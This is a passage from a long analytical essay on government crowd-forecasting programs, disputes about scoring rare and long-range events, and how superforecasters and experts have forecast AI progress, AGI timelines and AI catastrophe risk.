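IARPA kept testing related ideas outside the agencies. SciCast, DAGGRE's successor for science and technology, let traders bet on how one technical advance would affect the chance of another.

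SciCast provides little evidence about whether superforecasting works on science questions, because it did not use the Good Judgment Project's system of training, elite teams and weighted polls. Its record, good or bad, would mainly be evidence about combinatorial markets.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition of 2018 and 2019 tested whether computers could make ordinary forecasters more accurate. Volunteers on the SAGE team's website could see historical data about a question and, in some conditions, a statistical model's forecast based on those data. The system then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to people and models with better records.

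The SAGE team reported results from 1,085 users and 398 questions over eight months. The combined system was more accurate than a baseline that used only human forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw machine forecasts also did better than those who saw only the historical data.

This is encouraging for an agency with more questions than forecasters. But a statistical model needs a series of past data, such as oil prices or monthly counts of attacks. IARPA created ACE for the many security questions that lack such data, and the competition gives less reason to expect models to help with those. Beating ordinary volunteers is also much easier than beating superforecasters.

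IARPA's third program, FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings), returned to the "contingent" part of ACE's name. It dealt with questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can check the answers to such questions in the real world, so FOCUS used the strategy game *Civilization V* as a simulated world. Researchers could change one condition, run the game again and compare the outcome with people's forecasts.

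Suppose a country in the game goes to war in 30 of 100 runs, and in 60 of 100 runs when its neighbor has a larger army. A forecaster who says the larger army would double the risk of war is right, and the researchers can confirm this because they can rerun the game, which they can't do with real history.

Using a game solves the scoring problem, but the skill may not transfer outside it, because forecasters can learn a game's rules and its leaders are software. Little about the program's results is public, so it can't yet support the claim that people who forecast well are also good at judging what a different policy would have done.

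### Why the agencies adopted so little

The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took responsibility for the classified market but then handed it back. IARPA decided that running a permanent service was not its job, and the market's funding expired in 2020. One person told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had ever cited the market.

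To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. They sorted the answers by obstacle, and most answers included more than one.

| Obstacle | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 |
| Lack of interest from decision-makers | 14 |
| Doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy | 12 |
| Difficulty of use | 2 |
| Lack of transparency | 2 |

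Analysts had little to gain from using the forecasts. No office was responsible for including them in reports, and as one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Analysts also had something to lose, because a prediction market gives junior and senior analysts' opinions the same standing and creates a record of who was wrong.

Many analysts feared being scored before these programs began. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman write in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the intelligence community resist scientific measurement of accuracy and prefer to have critics review the analysis. Reviews can catch bad reasoning, but they can't show whether, for example, events an agency calls "likely" happen only a third of the time. Friedman and Zeckhauser add in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*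 that without systematic scoring, nobody can tell whether the agencies deserve their reputation for failure. The public remembers a few disasters, which may be unrepresentative. Good analysts therefore have a reason to want their forecasts scored, even though many of them fear it.

Some policymakers also doubted that better probabilities would help them. One interviewee argued that most major decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is surely true of some decisions, but it can't be true of all. If a precaution costs $3 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, it is worth taking only when the chance of the loss is above 30%, so it makes sense at 40% but not at 20%.

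A stronger criticism is that the programs often chose questions because they were easy to score rather than because anyone needed the answers. One interviewee thought the tools made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which neither program systematically summarized for them. ACE had the material to do this, because its volunteers had written hundreds of thousands of rationales.

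Many interviewees thought a powerful supporter could fix most of this. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast, analysts would have a reason to include it. Samotin and colleagues agree, and consider senior officials' lack of interest the most fundamental problem. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they approached people with links to earlier forecasting projects and mainly asked how to make future programs last, not why the old ones had failed. People answering that question will naturally think of a sponsor.

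The market's closure in 2020 is harder to explain by ignorance of the results, because Tetlock and Gardner's book had been out for five years and thousands of people inside the agencies had used the market. But some of their colleagues remained unimpressed, including one analyst who said he had no idea the market was valuable and had assumed its users were bored people without real work to do.

Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees whether the agencies should require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, and 60 percent liked the idea. Opponents thought analysts would treat it as a formality. A limited version that requires analysts to respond only when the crowd's forecast is far from their own seems worth trying. It would usually take little time and would focus attention on questions where one side is probably wrong.

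Ten interviewees chose the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to host a new program, and eight chose the National Intelligence Council, which had already given up that role once. Of the 18 who expressed a view on secrecy, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both a classified and an unclassified platform, and three wanted only a classified one. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, also lists usability and question writing among the things a program must get right to last.

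### Official crowd forecasting after 2020

Britain has gone further than the United States in keeping forecasting inside government. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, civil servants, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics use its platform, Cosmic Bazaar, to forecast geopolitical events anonymously and debate them. Anonymity addresses one of the American interviewees' main worries, since a junior official can disagree with a senior one without either knowing it. But an active platform does not necessarily have influence. The American market had thousands of users too, and almost no reports cited it.

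The closest American successor is run outside the intelligence agencies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started a public forecasting site called Foretell in 2020. It later became INFER and moved to the University of Maryland, then to RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. RAND now calls it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Members of the public can forecast policy questions, and officials can see the results.

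An early result from Foretell also suggested that a forecaster's label is no substitute for a current track record. Leech and Yagudin report that a team including Yagudin beat the site's designated team of "top forecasters", with a relative score four times as good. Yagudin is not a neutral source on his own team's win, and one tournament can't show that the other team lacked skill. But an agency that hires forecasters for their past results should keep scoring them on its own questions.

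## Long horizons and rare events

The Good Judgment Project's results all come from questions whose answers could be checked, usually within months. In the first two seasons, questions stayed open for 102 days on average. IARPA also wanted the outcomes to be uncertain. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the question writers looked for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013. They avoided questions that hardly anyone can answer better than chance, such as whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, and ones that everybody gets right, such as whether a nuclear war will kill more than 100 million people tomorrow.

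This makes sense for a contest, because neither extreme separates good forecasters from bad ones. But governments also worry about events that are very unlikely, decades away or both, and ACE provides little evidence about those.

### What one bad miss can show

The first season's China Sea question shows how an unlikely event affects scores. Good forecasters started near 20% and had gone lower by December 11, 2011, when the fatal stabbing of a coast guard officer resolved the question as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

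Someone who said 15% throughout would have scored about 1.44, and someone who said 19% would have scored about 1.31. The stabbing is evidence for the 19% forecaster by a ratio of only 19 to 15. If the two had seemed equally good beforehand, there would now be a 56% chance that the 19% forecaster was better.

Lowering the forecast over time was also correct. If clashes happen at a steady rate that gives a 20% chance over four months, the chance on December 10, with three weeks left, is about 4%. A forecaster who did this calculation would have scored 1.85 that day.

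A miss like this counts much more against a forecaster who was nearly certain. If one forecaster had said 0.1% and a rival had said 20%, the stabbing would have favored the rival by 200 to 1. Although one surprise can discredit an extreme forecast, it can't rank two forecasters who both thought the event was unlikely but possible.

A single unlikely event can still distort a leaderboard. Participants answered an average of 48 questions that season, according to Mellers and colleagues. For someone who had forecast 15%, the stabbing raised the average score over 48 questions by about 0.03, enough to cancel most of the improvement from probability training.

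Mellers and colleagues call the stabbing a "close-call counterfactual", an event that people can easily imagine turning out otherwise. The label is fair, but it's close to the old excuse that something "almost happened", which scoring was supposed to rule out.

### How often and how much

The China Sea question resolved as yes because one man died in a clash. It would have resolved the same way, and forecasters would have received the same scores, if the clash had started a war between China and South Korea. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, makes this the core of his objection.

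Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish "binary" predictions, which are right or wrong, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss can take many values. Most real-world exposures are vanilla. Someone may correctly predict that a company will be profitable, but its profit could be $1 or $10 billion. In a passage reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, they write that a few people before 1914 saw that the great powers might go to war, but virtually nobody expected a war that would kill 20 million people.

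A company can therefore lose more money by following an accurate forecaster than by following an inaccurate one. Suppose it faces 100 separate threats. Full protection against each costs $1 million, and the company assumes that any threat that comes true will cost it $20 million, so it should buy protection when the chance is above 5%. One adviser gives each threat a 2% chance, and the other gives each a 10% chance. Exactly one threat comes true.

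The adviser who said 2% gets a Brier score of 0.020, and the one who said 10% gets 0.036, so the first is clearly more accurate (lower is better). Here is what following each of them costs:

| Actual loss from the event | Following the 2% adviser | Following the 10% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| $500 million | $500 million | $100 million |

The advisers' scores are the same in both rows because the Brier score doesn't factor in the size of the loss. But the company's mistake was the $20 million figure, not the 2%. If it had known that it could lose $500 million, protection would have been worth buying at any probability above 0.2%, and both advisers' estimates were higher than that. The example shows that a good probability isn't enough, not that it is useless.

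Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the general formula. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that the harm exceeds *x*. The expected harm from events worse than a threshold *K* is

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

The term *K* × *P*(*K*) counts every event past the threshold as if it were only just over, and the integral adds the rest of the harm. The integral matters most for *fat-tailed* quantities, for which huge events are rare but make up much of the total. In the standard model, *P*(*x*) is proportional to *x*^(−*α*), and a smaller *α* means a fatter tail. The whole expression then equals *K* × *P*(*K*) × *α* / (*α* − 1).

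If *α* is 3, leaving out the integral misses a third of the expected harm. If *α* is 1.1, the expected harm is 11 times *K* × *P*(*K*). At 1 or below it is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues put both wars and pandemics well below 1. (Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the real average is finite, but it depends mostly on how bad the worst case could be.)

The frequency and size of wars can also move in opposite directions. If the yearly chance of a war falls from 10% to 5% while its likely death toll rises from 1,000 to 100,000, a forecaster who lowers the probability is right, but expected deaths rise from 100 to 5,000 a year.

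Taleb and colleagues go too far when they conclude that skill at predicting an event's probability provides no information about its expected harm. If the likely size of a war stays the same, halving its probability halves the expected deaths. The probability is uninformative only when nobody has any idea how size and frequency are related.

### The argument between Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb and Tetlock later fell out over what their joint paper meant. In 2022 Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. They preferred extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies the largest events and how much worse the next one could be.

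Tetlock and colleagues replied that the program had never tried to assess extreme risks. It was meant to help analysts with short-range questions, and they thought the two approaches complemented each other. Forecasters estimate how likely a threat is, and policymakers decide how many false alarms they will put up with to avoid missing a real one. Tetlock and colleagues illustrated this with hypothetical curves based on rough estimates of forecasters' accuracy:

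| Real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better forecasters help at every level of caution, but they help least in the bottom row, which someone with Taleb's priorities would choose. A government that insists on catching 99% of threats will get false alarms nearly all the time, no matter who does its forecasting.

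Their stronger argument is that choosing precautions also requires estimating probabilities. People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, and society doesn't have the resources to guard against all of them. Taleb himself accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, and dismissing those requires judging, at least roughly, how likely they are.

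Tetlock and colleagues also conceded that they expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. They said nobody had tested whether the methods could produce teams that cope with extreme risks.

Taleb and colleagues replied that the point of the 2013 paper was the opposite of "complementary", and that this was why Taleb had refused to take part in IARPA's forecasting exercise. The paper's abstract does include a warning that using binary bets to hedge vanilla exposures "can be disastrous". But binary and vanilla measurements can both be worth having even if they are poor substitutes for each other.

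They also asked whether refining the chance of a South China Sea conflict from 15% to 17% would make a difference in practice. It usually wouldn't, because the change matters only when the break-even point for some precaution lies between the two numbers. Tetlock and colleagues had picked a more favorable example, in which a president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10% after briefings in the fall of 2019. A tenfold increase would justify many more precautions, if forecasters can tell 1% from 10%.

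Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to be open about the returns of his hedging strategies, and Taleb and colleagues asked why such good forecasters weren't rich. Neither point has much to do with whether probabilities help people prepare for disasters.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Scoring very small probabilities takes a lot of questions. Suppose one forecaster says 1% for every event on a long list and another says 0.1%. If the events are catastrophes, this tenfold difference matters enormously, but the Brier score hardly registers it:

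| Forecast | Brier score if the event does not happen | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.960 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 1.996 | 6.9 |

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better, but the log score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for rare events for this reason.

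As long as none of the events happens, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better under either rule. If the true chance of each event is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 happens. It takes about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

One event isn't enough to tell which forecaster is right, though. With 630 questions, a reasonable rule is to believe the 1% forecaster if at least three of the events happen and the 0.1% forecaster otherwise. This rule is wrong slightly less than 5% of the time if the true chance is 1%, and about 3% if it is 0.1%. Log scores rank the two forecasters the same way. Under Brier scores, the 1% forecaster takes the lead only after a fourth event, so if the true chance is 1%, the wrong forecaster scores better about 12% of the time.

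ACE asked a little over 400 questions in four years, so asking 630 would take more than six years at that pace. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent and equally likely, which is optimistic for wars or financial crises.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Long horizons cause a different problem because researchers have to wait for the answers. Old predictions are a poor substitute because many are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but the prediction gave no probability or margin of error, so it's hard to decide whether to call it right.

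While working on *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had collected some forecasts that avoid this problem. In the long-range study, he and his colleagues scored them after 25 years. Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

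The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One was to always predict no change, and the other was to give every country the average rate of change for the period. The second rule is hard to beat because it uses a rate that nobody knew in advance.

On nuclear weapons, specialists beat both rules by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. Other forecasters mostly beat the rules too, but narrowly. On ACE's scale, the specialists averaged 0.07 and the others 0.11 across all three horizons, while always predicting "no change" would have scored about 0.16.

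On questions about borders, specialists and nonspecialists both forecast more accurately than the average rate of change would have, but specialists did no better than nonspecialists (0.19 and 0.18). Accuracy also fell 2.5 times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well the same forecasts ranked the cases. Their measure is the chance that a case that came true received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so guessing gives 50%. For nuclear specialists it was 98% at 5 years and 97% at 25. For nonspecialists it fell from 93% to 89%, and on borders it fell from 86% to 75%.

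Poast (2023) suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the subject is so technical that a well-informed outsider will almost certainly miss something important. Borders, by contrast, change for many local reasons, and few people are experts on both Quebec and Kurdistan.

The average 25-year forecasts show where the nuclear specialists gained their advantage:

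| Country | Specialists | Others | Became a declared nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |

These are impressive forecasts, but only three countries went nuclear, and there were only four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The significance test treats each country at each horizon as a separate observation, for a total of 126, so Pakistan's 1998 tests count five times. The study is good evidence that some 25-year forecasts can beat simple rules, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

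It also provides little evidence about small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down anything closer to zero than to 10%, so a 3% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both became zero. Zero made up 65% of all answers.

Many forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. A steady 10% chance every five years comes to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people who gave 10% or higher for the first period gave forecasts for longer periods that were too low by this arithmetic, though the nuclear specialists came closest to it.

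The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The specialists put it at 5% and the others at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, as forecasters who give a danger a lower probability than others do will until it happens. If a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the specialists would have had the worse log score, 3.21 against 2.63.

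The same problem affects more recent forecasts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), 110 experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, while 41 superforecasters gave 1%. If no such catastrophe occurs, that outcome will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 95, which is almost no evidence. If one does occur, it will favor the experts by 5 to 1. The outcome will do little to show which group was right, and the same is true of forecasts of catastrophe from AI.

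## What superforecasters have forecast about AI

Since 2022, superforecasters have made many forecasts about artificial intelligence for the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. On the AI questions that have resolved so far, they greatly underestimated progress. AI specialists also underestimated it, but by less.

### Tournaments for questions nobody can score yet

Forecasts of whether humans will go extinct by 2100 cannot be checked for decades, and no one would be left to check them if extinction happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-range questions whose answers are informative about the long run.

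They propose adding *reciprocal scoring*, in which skilled forecasters predict each other's judgments. Suppose an AI expert thinks there is a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and has to guess the superforecasters' median estimate. If the median is 0.4%, a guess of 0.5% scores better than a guess of 5%. The organizers can score this immediately, and it rewards people for understanding those who disagree with them. But it measures how well forecasters know each other's opinions, so if they all share a mistake, the best score goes to whoever predicts that mistake most accurately.

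The institute also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether forecasters who are accurate on short-range questions tend to hold a particular view of long-range risks. If the most accurate forecasters were consistently either more or less worried than everyone else, that would be a reason to trust their view.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

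The institute's first large attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the experts might know something about humanity's future because they had studied the dangers, and the superforecasters because they had a record of accuracy, though only over short periods.

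The tournament had 172 questions and four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts on their own.
2. They discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
3. The organizers mixed experts and superforecasters in new teams.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and its members made their final forecasts.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) explains that participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. There was some reason to expect this to work, since the Good Judgment Project's volunteers had usually improved their forecasts when someone else's explanation persuaded them to change.

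The final median forecasts for 2100 were far apart. A "catastrophe" here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

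(The experts in the first two rows are AI specialists. The other two rows include specialists from every field.)

The groups disagreed more about AI than about risk in general. The AI experts' median probability for an AI catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters', while for a catastrophe from any cause the experts' median was only about twice as high.

The groups also disagreed about timing. They estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, and experts gave it 9%. For 2050, the superforecasters' median was 21%. Using one person's opinion makes the question easy to resolve, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as the technology.

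### Why the debate changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

This is odd if both sides were weighing evidence. A superforecaster who learns that many well-informed people think a risk is eight times higher should usually raise their estimate at least a little, and the experts have a similar reason to lower theirs. If each side had given the other's view the same weight as its own, their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI would have met between 1% and 2%.

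Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports what they already believe when they face little risk of embarrassment, and a forecast for 2100 carries almost no such risk. As evidence, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

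That evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone could reasonably expect little change by 2024 and disaster by 2070, and so make extreme forecasts only at long range. The finding also concerns the most worried participants, so it can't explain why the superforecasters were equally hard to persuade. Both groups had good reasons to discount what the other told them. Experts who study AI risk often chose the subject because they already thought AI was dangerous, and superforecasters had learned from years of scored questions that dramatic predictions usually fail.

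### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

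The AI questions were an exception. Three of them concerned standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

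| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more each time. On a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% for something that happened would score 1.91 on ACE's scale, where 2 is the worst possible score. The experts' 8.6% would score 1.67, which is also very poor.

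Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology and overestimated progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
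| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tons a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both tables, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A tournament with more questions about hydrogen and fewer about language models could therefore have made the superforecasters look like the better group.

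Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The questions favored these rules, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants did beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were as far below the median participant's as the 3rd percentile is below the 50th.

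### A panel that answers every month

AI changes so fast that a single tournament's forecasts soon go out of date. In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly survey, or wave, has new questions, and the institute repeats some of them later to see how opinions have changed.

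Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analyzed the first three waves, including 1.7 million words of rationales. The great majority of forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that leaders of AI companies were warning about. The experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. About half of this variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

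Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's importance. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists estimated how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Credit cards are an example of level 7, electricity of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

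The second of those surveys also asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
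- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

These dates also assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which both groups considered 80% likely. The superforecasters' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (half of 80%). The experts gave AGI a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, so their overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

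Even so, the superforecasters have changed their forecasts a lot since 2022, when they gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050. The size of the change is uncertain because the 2022 question depended on Nick Bostrom's judgment, while the newer one depends on a panel using a demanding definition. The superforecasters are also no longer more skeptical than the experts on every AI question, since their median date for AGI is now three years earlier.

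### Three and a half hours

The same survey asked how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete by the end of 2026, a question that will resolve soon. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest task at which a system succeeded 80% of the time was about 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected this to reach 3.5 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the public 3.

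On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and 24 minutes below the superforecasters', with more than seven months to go.

A rise from 1.5 to 3.5 hours between April 20 and December 31 would mean doubling about every seven months. Mythos doubled the record in less than three weeks. One release is a poor guide to the overall pace, because the record jumps when companies release new models and stays flat in between. But the superforecasters' median will probably prove too low, because for it to be right, the record could rise by only another 13% during the rest of 2026.

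Superforecasters again expected faster AI progress than experts did. Their median forecast for when a system would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### Forecasts of harm and benefit

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the next wave, in May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters thus considered such an event more likely than experts did, although in 2022 they were skeptical about far larger disasters.

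The panel's experts gave separate forecasts, under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

| AI catastrophe by | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

As with ACE's "what if" questions, nobody will ever be able to check the column that doesn't apply.

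In the same wave, superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, so a forecaster who had foreseen the intervention would get no credit for it yet.

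Wave 10, in June and July, covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters also expected rapid progress to reduce deaths, but by less than the experts did.

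Some of the panel's questions are hard to interpret. The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized one of them in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. It asked how many panelists would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but the institute had presented the answers as the chance of each scenario. Someone certain that progress will be slow might still answer 20% for rapid, because they expect 20% of panelists to judge it wrongly. titotal thought many respondents had probably misread the long question anyway. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

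One wave asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment Inc. has a commercial interest in superforecasters' reputation, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the institute's blog post left out nuance from the full report.

### Explaining the misses

The superforecasters probably erred on AI partly because they relied too much on base rates, which the Good Judgment Project had taught forecasters to start from. Most of the events that ACE asked about didn't happen, and someone who has learned from hundreds of such questions will be slow to predict that a computer will win gold at a mathematics olympiad within three years. The superforecasters were also more cautious than the experts about climate, which supports this explanation.

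Base rates can also point to rapid change. If scores on a test have been rising quickly, the speed of the rise is itself a base rate. It is harder to decide which history to use. Starting from how often computers match the best students at something new can lead to a very different forecast than starting from how fast language models have been improving.

The superforecasters' lack of technical knowledge probably explains some of the difference between them and the experts. Experts gave the four AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and Leech and Yagudin had guessed that expertise might matter more in fields like machine learning. But the superforecasters had spent months in a tournament with AI experts and could have adopted their forecasts. A lack of knowledge also can't explain why the experts' forecasts were too low.

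The format also kept superforecasters from updating often, which is one of their strengths. The 2022 tournament stopped accepting updates on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then held forecasters to those numbers for almost three years. Most of them would surely have raised their estimates if they could. This fits their later answers to the panel, in which they revised their view of AI's importance more than the experts did.

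Some forecasts failed within weeks, too soon for being unable to update to be an excuse. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

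A reader's comment on that post makes the miss look a little less dramatic. The hard section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five. The four best earlier systems had solved three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 added two. On such a small test, a couple of problems can make a forecast look years out of date, though the forecast for 2026 was still much too low.

### Four questions or one?

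The superforecasters' best defense is that there were only four AI questions, and they were closely related. If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would give about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, so the results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who underestimated that would have missed on all four questions, so the four misses may be little more evidence than a single miss. Each question alone favors the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. The superforecasters also made up for these misses on the other 34 resolved questions, which counts in their favor.

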